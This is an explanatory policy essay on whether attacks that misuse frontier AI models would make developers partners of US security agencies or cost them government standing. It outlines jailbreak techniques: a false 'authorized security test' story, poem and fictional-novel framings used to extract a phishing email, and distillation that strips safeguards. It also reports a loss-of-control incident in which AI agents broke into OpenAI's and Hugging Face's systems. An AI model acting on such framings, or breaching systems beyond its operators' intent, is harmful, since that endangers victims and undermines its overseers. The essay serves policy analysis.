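# Would attacks that misuse AI make frontier developers national-security partners?

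## What would count as partnership, and what as loss of standing?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to AI models that can write software, search it for security flaws and work through long computing tasks with little supervision. A hospital can use such a model to protect its network, and a criminal group can use it to break in. Suppose a group tells the model that it is running an authorized security test, and over a few days the model maps the hospital's network, finds a way in and copies the patient records, which the group then holds for ransom. Officials in Washington have to decide how to treat the company that sold access to the model. The company could help catch the group and protect other hospitals, because it probably has the attackers' account details and a record of what they typed, and its engineers know the model better than anyone in government.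 But it also built the model, sold the group access and failed to notice the attack.

Most frontier AI companies are American, so this question is mainly about the United States. An attack that misuses AI could draw these companies closer to the defense and intelligence agencies, or it could cost them the government's trust.

### Developers, attacks and safeguards

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Which companies qualify is a matter of degree, but California's 2025 law SB 53 sets a fixed threshold, covering companies that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

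A misuse attack is deliberate harm by people outside the developer who use its model as a tool. A loss-of-control incident is harm done by a model acting against its operators' intent, with no outside attacker directing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, also covers malicious use and malfunctions in separate chapters. The distinction matters for blame because a loss of control leaves no criminal to pursue, only the developer and whoever was running the model. Some cases are near the border. If an attacker gives a model a target and leaves it to work alone for a week, that is still misuse, because the attacker wanted the harm that results.

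California's SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack on a hospital that people directed throughout would meet none of these three conditions, however much damage it did.

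Developers try to stop models from helping with harm by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards, and the false story about an authorized security test is a simple example. Jailbreaks are common. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass safeguards about half the time. So a successful jailbreak is poor evidence that a developer was careless. The time its monitoring took to catch the attackers would be better evidence.

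All of this assumes a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer controls. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can log them, refuse them or close the account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run it without the developer's supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have had no logs to hand over and no account to close. A hosted model's developer can help investigators because it controls the model, and that control also makes it fair to ask why it did not step in.

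### Two views, and a mixture

On the partnership view, a misuse attack would bring developers closer to defense and intelligence agencies. Officials would need the developer's records, engineers and models, and the developer would want warnings about hostile hackers that only an intelligence agency can give. In the hospital case, officials would have another reason to work with the developer, because Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) already directs them to help rural hospitals get AI tools to defend themselves.

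On the blame view, officials, victims and the public would blame the attack on the developer's weak safeguards, and the developer would lose standing. Standing here means access to officials, government work, influence over rules and freedom to release models. The more vivid the harm, on this view, the less people would care that a criminal gave the model its instructions.

A government can also punish a developer and work with it at the same time. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes Anthropic in roughly that position in August 2026. The Pentagon had named the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or limits the use of a supplier on security grounds. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was experimenting with versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that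 the company had at first kept it from the public. The designation followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on certain military uses, not an outside attack, so it's unclear from this case whether an attack would lead to the same mix of punishment and cooperation.

### Signs an observer could check

Five kinds of evidence would point to partnership, including new contracts and cleared staff, meaning employees whom the government permits to see classified information. New contracts are the easiest to see because the Pentagon announces large awards, though a renewal of old work would count for little. Cleared staff are harder to count because companies seldom publish how many they have.

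Early government access to models is another sign of partnership, though Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving it for security testing. An agency that sees a model weeks before the public does has a closer relationship with the company than a customer of its ordinary service.

Shared threat intelligence means information about who is attacking and how. Kristina Walter, then head of the NSA center that works with private companies on cyber defense, described to The Washington Times (2024) an arrangement in which the agency would tell a few frontier companies what it knew about foreign states misusing AI, so that the companies could disrupt the activity. In the hospital example, the NSA would pass on the attackers' known methods, and the developer would search its accounts for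 those methods.

The last sign of partnership is that developers have a say in the rules. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" a week after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The meeting is weak evidence of influence, and an official rule that adopted a company's proposed wording would be much stronger evidence.

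Loss of standing would leave traces of its own:

- Exclusion from government work, whether through a formal designation or through agencies quietly letting contracts lapse.
- Forced withdrawal of a model, where officials make a developer pull or restrict it. A developer that holds a model back by its own choice, as Anthropic did with Mythos, has lost nothing in this sense.
- Lawsuits by victims or by public authorities over the harm. Anthropic's own suit against the Pentagon is a dispute about standing, but nobody in it is claiming damages for an attack.
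- Mandatory licensing, meaning that a developer needs official permission before it may release a model.
- Replacement by rivals in work the developer used to do. Buying from a competitor as well does not show this, since a national security directive of June 2026 encourages agencies to use several suppliers anyway.

Early access and licensing can be hard to tell apart. Executive Order 14409 requests voluntary early access from developers and rules out a mandatory license. Yet VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to a secret regulatory regime. Early access is a form of cooperation if a developer can refuse it and still release its model and keep its government work.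 Otherwise, the developer has lost some of its freedom to release models, whatever the arrangement is called.

Lawsuits and designations tend to become public, while clearances and shared intelligence mostly do not, so a tally from news reports would probably overstate the evidence for the blame view. But VandeHei's report suggests that some restrictions are hidden too, which would skew the tally the other way.

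### Three agencies

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive computer systems. It belongs to the Defense Department, and its director also leads US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, according to a nominee's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the director decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models", the ones the government wants to see before release. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the top models for dangerous abilities. The agency also wants the models for its own use, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One, citing The New York Times, adds that the agency has been testing how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North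 Korean and Iranian networks. That use gives the NSA a reason to stay on good terms with a model's developer even when other officials want to punish the company.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the civilian counterpart. It sits in the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, and tests models under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. A task force that includes experts from Defense and the NSA connects this work to the security agencies, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government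 Taskforce* describes. CAISI's own position is less secure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter with questions about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In September 2026 the president ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the body, still better known as CAISI, now appears on its website as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

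The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, can buy from AI companies or exclude them as suppliers. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signs contracts with them, and its leadership made the supply-chain finding against Anthropic, parts of which a federal judge has temporarily blocked. The NSA is also part of the department, so in the same month the department can be a developer's customer, its opponent in court and its source of secret warnings. Different parts of the department may therefore view the same company differently.

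None of the three would run the criminal investigation into the hospital break-in, which would normally fall to the FBI. They matter for what happens to the company afterwards.

### Relations in mid-2025

An attack can only have caused changes that came after it. Several signs of partnership already existed by the summer of 2025, before the first large attack using a frontier model became public.

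MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI reached testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its tone. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025, he complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

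The technical work continued regardless. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes the previous year or so of this work, as the two companies disclosed it that September. Researchers found two flaws in OpenAI's systems that the company's engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker. By combining the flaws with a known hijacking technique, the researchers could take over another user's AI agent half the time. Anthropic gave American and British government testers access to the filters meant to catch jailbreaks, and the testing revealed a jailbreak so serious that the company rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it. Officials who had seen this work would not be shocked if safeguards failed in an attack, but they might ask what the company had done about the warnings.

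On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the department may spend under an award, so the four together could reach $800 million but guaranteed far less. The awards run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). The companies were to build "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps on its own, for military, intelligence and office tasks. According to the release, the companies would also benefit by coming to understand national security needs better.

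xAI's award is a small piece of evidence against the blame view. Its chatbot Grok had recently made headlines for promoting Nazi ideology, as SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) pointed out, and the company got the same ceiling as the others. Offensive output is a long way from a crippled hospital, though, and the contract was probably well advanced before the scandal broke.

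So no attack is needed to explain why a frontier developer had a Pentagon contract and a government testing agreement in 2026. The NSA's role does need explaining, because it changed within a year. In mid-2025, the formal route for showing the government an unreleased model went through a civilian body in the Commerce Department. A year later, the NSA's director was deciding which models needed a closer look.

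## Why might an attack by outsiders bring developers and security agencies closer?

The argument for the partnership view has five steps. First, people blame the attacker rather than the company whose model the attacker used. Second, the developer has things that the government lacks. Third, the government needs them sooner than it could build its own. Fourth, the developer has something to gain by helping. Fifth, much of what the two sides would share is sensitive, so they need clearances, contracts and secrecy, which tend to outlast the emergency. The argument fails if people blame the developer or if the government can get what it needs elsewhere.

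### Who gets the blame

Chinese state hackers broke into American phone networks in the Salt Typhoon campaign and into other critical infrastructure in the Volt Typhoon campaign. Google's *AI and the future of national security* cites both as reasons for companies and agencies to work together more closely. Google has an interest in saying so, but it is common to argue that because the breaches were attacks on the country, the government and the companies should repel them together. On the partnership view, officials would see a misuse attack the same way, especially if a foreign government was behind it.

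An AI developer is in a more awkward position than a phone company, because its product did some of the hacking. When OpenAI called for a collective defense against AI attacks in August 2026, CPO Magazine's *OpenAI* described the company as perhaps the one most directly responsible for the new threat. The magazine was referring to an incident in July, when AI agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and then into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's president, Brockman, recounts the incident in *The Defender’s Window*.

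That was a loss-of-control incident, though, with no criminal to pursue. It was among the breaches that led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner. A defender of the partnership view could argue that an outside attacker would have drawn away much of the anger, but this is a guess from a single case. It also assumes that officials can identify the attacker. Hackers who use rented servers may stay anonymous for weeks, and during that time the developer is the only party the public can name.

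### What the developer has to offer

Besides its logs, engineers and power to close accounts, the developer has models that search software for flaws and help fix them. Agencies already find these models useful. According to *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to look for flaws in software that EU institutions run. OpenAI reports that all the flaws found now have fixes.

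The developer has no logs if the attackers use an open-weight model, and such attacks are getting easier. In 2026, OpenAI began releasing its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, but Brockman notes that various companies have since released open-weight models with such capabilities. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies, warned Congress in June 2026 about another route to such models (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). In distillation, one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's stronger model, and the new model picks up the abilities but not the safeguards. If the company then releases it openly, attackers can use it without interference.

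The developer's models and engineers would still be useful in such a case. After attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free computing credits, along with access to its cybersecurity models and technical help (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). OpenAI did not say that the attackers had used AI.

So the developer has something to offer even when it has no logs. But the same example makes the misuse less important. If officials want a developer's models and engineers, they would want them after any serious cyberattack, or before one. When attackers misuse the developer's own model, the developer can add only its logs and its power to close accounts.

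### Why officials would ask and not order

Officials talk as though they need the companies. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours. He wanted a flexible structure for sharing information, CIO Dive (2026) reported. At the same conference, Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, called collaboration with industry "key and critical," Kapko reported for CyberScoop. According to SC Media's *Secure by design AI pushed by US government*, the administration wants companies to share information about threats and federal agencies to do any hacking back.

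But the government can compel some of the help it needs from the companies. A court can order a developer to hand over its logs, and the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to fill government orders first. The government might therefore have little reason to make the company a partner.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the US government would want companies to join a large national AI project willingly, because it has had little interest or experience in running nationalized industries for decades. The Defense Production Act would be of limited help, since it mostly determines whose orders are filled first. The paper doesn't discuss an attack, but its reasoning seems right for the help of engineers, since no court can order them to be quick and inventive. It is less convincing for companies'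 logs, which a court can order them to hand over.

Officials may have little reason to keep calling the developer once the hospital has its records back and the attackers have lost their accounts. The urgency would last only if officials expected more attacks, and by August 2026 many already did.

### What the developer gains

So far, developers have covered much of the cost of helping defenders, though money would be the obvious reward for doing so. OpenAI's Daybreak program, which gives approved defenders access to its cybersecurity models, is free for the Ukrainian government and heavily subsidized for American utilities. This may still be good business, because a water utility that has used subsidized tools for six months could well pay for them afterwards.

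Companies that help also get less visible rewards. InternetUA's *OpenAI надасть Україні систему Daybreak* (2026) reports that Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told the BBC that large technology companies have helped Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return. A company that sees Russian attacks early can protect its other customers better.

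Developers' influence over regulation is harder to show, because they can evidently win support for their tools without winning agreement on the rules. In *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, Johnson (2026) reports that Naz Durakoğlu, the Democratic staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described agreement "pretty much across the board" that American infrastructure operators should adopt defensive AI tools, but said regulation remains a sticking point.

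Working with security agencies also draws criticism. UNN's *OpenAI considers NATO contract for AI deployment*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that a deal with the Pentagon had brought "very negative PR for us in the short term". Altman still thought the decision was correct. There would probably be less criticism after an attack, because few employees or customers would object to helping a hospital, though they might object if the same relationship later led to military work.

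### Whether sharing needs secrecy

Companies and agencies already share a good deal of information without clearances. The Frontier Model Forum's members have voluntarily agreed to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, and many developers also have direct channels to the government, including CAISI. Meserole wants officials to build on these channels, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions.

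Some of the most useful information can't be shared this way. The NSA can easily give a developer the address of a hostile server, but it will not openly explain how it knows that the server belongs to a particular Russian unit. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, therefore proposes both classified and unclassified channels, with secret briefings modeled on those that operators of critical infrastructure already get.

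The information developers give the government is seldom classified, but it is still sensitive. Their logs contain customers' private data, and a description of a working jailbreak would help other attackers. Meserole asks for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain what they tell the government. An attack could therefore lead to a lot of sharing that requires lawyers and confidentiality but no staff with security clearances. Whether the sharing goes beyond that depends mostly on whether a foreign state is involved.

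### The first 72 hours

Suppose the developer's monitoring flags the hospital attackers' account while they are still copying patient records. Within an hour or two, an analyst can read the whole exchange, including the false story about an authorized security test, the commands the model wrote, and the passwords it found. The account has an email address, a payment card and the internet addresses its users logged in from. A search for the same card turns up two more accounts, and someone has started using one of them to scan a second hospital. The analyst can't see what the attackers did with other tools, and can't tell who they are because the card is stolen and the addresses belong to rented servers.

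The developer has to decide when to close the accounts. Closing them at once protects the second hospital, but leaving them open for a few hours would let investigators watch the attackers, who may move to another model if they lose this one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which someone uses a hosted model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer blocks the attacker's addresses. Six hours after the discovery, it calls a government agency on an emergency line to describe the attack and share what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid company and passes the details to law enforcement.

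In the hospital case, the developer would call the FBI and both hospitals. It would probably also call its competitors, since they can search their own accounts for the stolen card.

By Tuesday, the FBI wants the developer to preserve the logs and say nothing in public. The NSA wants to compare the attackers' methods with those of foreign groups it tracks, and the hospital wants its systems back. The developer wants to know who the attackers are, partly because an attack by a foreign intelligence service would embarrass it much less than one by a teenager with a stolen credit card. It also wants a promise that what it hands over will not reach its competitors, the press or the hospital's lawyers.

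By Thursday morning, the developer's engineers have worked out how the false story got past the filters and are testing a fix. Officials ask whether the same trick works on other companies' models, which these engineers can help answer better than almost anyone. Then they ask when the account first did something suspicious. If the scans began nine days before anyone noticed, officials will see that in the logs. The developer can't give the government the records that identify the attackers without also revealing how slow it was to notice them.

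### Forecasts of closer ties

People were predicting a closer relationship well before 2026, mostly for reasons other than misuse. The best-known forecast is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expects the relationship to be driven by the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The essay *IV. The Project* predicts that the security agencies will get involved as the race intensifies, and that by 2027 or 2028 there will be "some form of government AGI project".

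The political half of this forecast has done badly so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essays with events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on track. But the leading companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the deadlines have yet to pass.

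Soft nationalization, a rival idea from 2024, has the government gain control in small steps as models improve and officials grow more worried. It does this through oversight, contracts, reporting duties and limits on who may use a model, with ownership as the last resort. This idea has held up better. By the autumn of 2026, the Pentagon had contracts with several developers and the NSA's director was deciding which models the government should see before release, neither of which required government ownership.

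Others expected theft to bring the two sides together. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief, written before the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, argues that companies can't protect their unreleased models from Chinese spies without help. It recommends that intelligence agencies warn companies about attempted thefts and that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The theft of a model also triggers closer ties in *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025. Theft fits the partnership view better than misuse does because the developer is plainly the victim, whereas the victim of a misuse attack is someone else, who may want compensation.

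*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review in 2026, says the outcome depends on how each government perceives the risk and on possible leaps in AI development. A misuse attack could change that perception and so speed up a process that was already going on. The partnership view gives such an attack a larger role.

Few of these forecasts distinguish the effects of misuse from those of accidents. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) lists the two as separate risks but doesn't link the government's response to either one in particular. It suggests that officials may seek more control over AI as they become more aware of its implications for national security. It is unclear whether people who expect an attack to bring partnership would expect the same from an accident, though the reaction to the Hugging Face breach suggests that they shouldn't.

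### Proposals for a formal tie

Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, wants the law to require developers to report incidents. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, backed by test results. Anything that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that its safeguards could withstand jailbreaks, the hospital attack would count even if the attackers got nothing. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most.

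The deadline comes from other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must report an incident within one to 24 hours, depending on its severity, and laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes. These industries must also report near misses. In 2024, one nuclear operator had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of order for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger.

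After the emergency, the agency could examine the model and the logs and require every relevant developer to make changes. In the electricity grid example, it starts this work on day 20, finds that the attacker used a new jailbreak, and orders developers to test for similar ones before release. Ortega concedes that the scheme rewards a developer for claiming as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review the documents in advance to prevent this. How the scheme would apply to open-weight models is unclear.

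The scheme looks like a partnership on the first day, with a phone line, named contacts on both sides and a common enemy, but by day 20 it is regulation. It applies equally to misuse and loss of control, since either could weaken a claim in the document and start the same 24-hour countdown.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose something closer to a partnership: an information sharing and analysis center, like those that banks and other industries have long used to warn their members about hackers. Their main worry is secret tampering with models, but the center would also be useful after a misuse attack. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up. Its members would be five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the companies that run large data centers, and four government bodies (the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the office that oversees the intelligence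 agencies).

Agencies would tell developers which foreign groups were targeting them and how, and would share unpublished software flaws. Developers would in turn report incidents, new kinds of attack and early signs of a coordinated campaign. Competitors could break antitrust law by exchanging such details, so Banerjee and Aarne want the department to create an explicit legal protection for doing so. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a center with the same name, but they point out that this center would serve industries that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

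Meserole's advice to improve existing channels counts against building another one. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 created Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse where agencies and companies share information about AI cyber threats. If the hospital attack happened tomorrow, the developer would not need a new institution to reach the government. An attack might still settle questions the proposals leave open, such as whether reporting is mandatory and who sees the results.

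### Developers as suppliers of defense

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 organizations published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with banks and security companies. According to Axios' summary in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signers had only months to prepare. They describe a "defenders' window", a limited period in which AI can help defenders fix old weaknesses before attackers find them.

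OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* makes requests that closely follow the partnership view. The signers want governments to share threat intelligence, pay for the defense of essential services, "impose costs on attackers" and speed up "trusted access" programs, which give selected organizations powerful AI models for security work. They want frontier developers to provide access, money and training and to share threat assessments with governments, but they request no new rules for developers.

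The letter is hard to credit to a misuse attack, because it came out the day after OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, which no outsider had directed. Developers were already offering to help before the breach, through Daybreak, which dates from earlier in 2026, and Anthropic's similar Project Glasswing. This weakens the cynical view that they were using the letter to change the subject.

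OpenAI followed the offer a week later with a pledge of $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, mostly for organizations that can't afford large security teams, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. It aims to spend the money within about six months, starting in the United States. Daybreak provides the company's main models for ordinary defensive work and lets approved organizations use specialized models for more sensitive tasks. When OpenAI made the pledge, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval, including, according to the company, defense and law enforcement organizations.

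Ukraine joined on September 23. The agreement with its Ministry of Digital Transformation covers the defense of civilian infrastructure, and Stan, citing the BBC, reports that it includes free use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, said the country faces about 15 cyberattacks a day. He expected the tools to sort alerts, read thousands of log entries and check software for flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* has since described similar work for NATO, and reports that NATO's use has reached 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month.

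Ukraine meets most of the conditions in the partnership argument. Russia is a clear culprit, the need is urgent, and OpenAI has useful tools and something to gain. But the agreement did not follow an attack that used OpenAI's own model. Johnson reports that Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, explained the hurry by saying that attackers would also try to use the tools as they spread. The expectation of misuse was enough to bring the two sides together. An actual attack would have to give them a further reason to cooperate, and it might also give officials a reason to be angry with the company.

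## Why might the same attack cost developers their standing?

Suppose that a month after the hospital attack, a senator questions the developer's chief executive at a public hearing. The senator first cites a blog post in which the company warned that criminals would use AI to hack hospitals, then a page on the company's website that promises safeguards against this. The logs show that the attackers got past the safeguards with a made-up story about a security test. The FBI thinks the attackers live in a country that will never hand them over. The senator finally asks why any agency should keep buying from the company.

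A critic arguing for the blame view would probably start by saying that the developer had warned of the danger and promised safeguards, and that the safeguards failed. The critic would then say that the developer is the only party officials and courts can reach, so officials will exclude it, restrict its models or replace it with a rival. The chief executive has several replies, some of which would be more persuasive in court than at the hearing. A determined attacker can beat any safeguard, other models would have worked as well, the company caught the attack itself, and punishing companies that disclose attacks teaches others to keep quiet.

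### The developer's own warnings

A critic could easily find a warning from a developer. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to a vetted group of defensive partners, according to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside audits of frontier models. He also wanted the government to block dangerous models as it grounds unsafe airplanes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026). Leath (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, quotes him as wanting this power only "in a narrow way".

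If officials ignored such a warning, the developer can say that it warned them. But if the developer released the model despite its own warning, the warning is evidence that it knew what could happen.

Developers can reply that companies will stop giving warnings and reporting attacks if officials use what they disclose against them. This is sound advice for officials, but it doesn't help the patients whose records the attackers stole. It is also less persuasive in the hospital case, because the hospital and the FBI know about the attack whether or not the developer reports it. The risk of silence is greater for attempts that failed or that only the developer could see, since officials have no other way to learn about them. A legal duty to report, such as the one Ortega proposes, would give companies less choice. The reply is therefore a good reason to be lenient with a company that reports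 early, but not with every company whose AI is misused in an attack.

### Promises and jailbreaks

How much a jailbreak embarrasses a developer depends on what the developer promised. One successful attack is enough to break a promise that the model would not help anyone hack a hospital. A developer that promised to catch most attackers within a day can miss one and still keep its promise, as long as it catches most of the others in time.

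In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) gives developers some support by arguing that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. People can phrase a request in endless ways, which makes filtering difficult, and a model may respond differently to the same prompt on different days. Researchers have got past safeguards by turning a forbidden request into a poem. In another example, a user gets a usable phishing email by pretending to write a novel about a persuasive employee of a ticket company. Two prompts later, the employee has to write to someone about exclusive concert tickets and ask for her credit card details.

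Rescorla's claim is about sophisticated users, though, and neither the poem nor the novel takes much skill. So this reply works best when the attacker was highly skilled. It also gives the senator reason to ask why the company released a model it knew it could not secure. The company would then have to defend a release decision it had months to consider, which may be harder than defending a filter that missed a clever trick.

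The developer has a stronger defense if it caught the attackers itself, as it did in the hospital example. Officials could reasonably count that in its favor, but they would have only the company's word for how many other attacks it had missed. The defense is strongest if the developer alerts the hospital before hearing from it, and very weak if a journalist uncovers the attack first.

### Whether another model would have worked

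Attackers who lose access to a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one. According to Rescorla, removing its safeguards reduces the model's ability only slightly, and uncensored versions are already easy to find. He writes that safeguards on hosted models at best force a well-funded attacker to supply its own computers and accept slightly worse results.

How much worse a free model would have served the attackers depends on the task. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, including the leading open-weight ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the American frontier. Almost any recent model can write a phishing email, so a developer whose model wrote one has a good case that it made little difference. The case is much weaker if the attackers relied on a flaw that only the newest models could find. Either way, it is awkward for the developer that the attackers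 could have used a free model but chose this one.

Even if a developer convinces people that the attacker could have used any of a dozen models, that may only shift the blame from one company to the whole industry. A legislator could then conclude that all of those models need a license.

### Negligence and the attacker's crime

To win a negligence case in the United States, a victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage and was closely enough connected to it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out these elements for an experiment with mock jurors. Someone else's crime can break the connection, in which case lawyers call it a superseding cause, but it generally doesn't if the risk of that kind of crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves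 the street door broken for months can't simply blame the burglar, because the lock was there to keep burglars out. The same reasoning could apply to a developer's safeguards, and the developer's own warnings would help show that it could foresee the crime. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer owed it a duty, that a reasonable developer would have done better, and that doing better would have prevented the theft. This last point depends partly on whether the attacker could have used another model. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to AI developers.

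Officials can blame a company without proving any of this. They can act within days, while a lawsuit takes years. They can also punish a developer that took reasonable care, or forgive a careless one whose models they need. The Pentagon's supply-chain finding against Anthropic involved no injured party. Courts can limit how officials punish a company, as a judge did in that case, but the company may have lost customers by then.

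### The party within reach

The developer is easy to find and has money, and its chief executive will appear if Congress calls. If the hospital can't find the attackers, it may try to collect from the developer, and some states' laws allow this even if the developer bears only a small share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another defendant 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the first defendant alone, which helps if the second can't be found. Under proportionate liability, the first defendant owes only $1,000. Many states have rules between these two, often with a threshold at 50% or 51% of the fault.

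Officials may pursue the developer even when they could find the users. When people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce illegal content, Elon Musk said they would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it themselves, but regulators were not convinced, according to Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press, *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argues that responsibility should stay with companies whose tools are easy to misuse. Its examples include companion chatbots and erotica, where the user is often the one at risk, so the argument would need some adjustment to apply to a criminal gang that uses AI to attack others.

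The public does not always blame the company that is easiest to find. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database of AI failures, along with 4,743 news and other reports about them. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for new laws came after incidents with no known developer, mostly deepfakes. The paper also found tentative evidence that organizations got more substantial responses than individual users did, which would favor a hospital. The database depends on media coverage, and the researchers downloaded it in March 2025, before the first large attack with a frontier model became public.

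In March 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14390 against online fraud by international criminal groups, some of whom use AI to fake video calls. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk says the order "skipped the toolmakers". Fraud with faked faces is already familiar, though, and the White House might respond differently to an attack that crippled a hospital.

### Whom people blame

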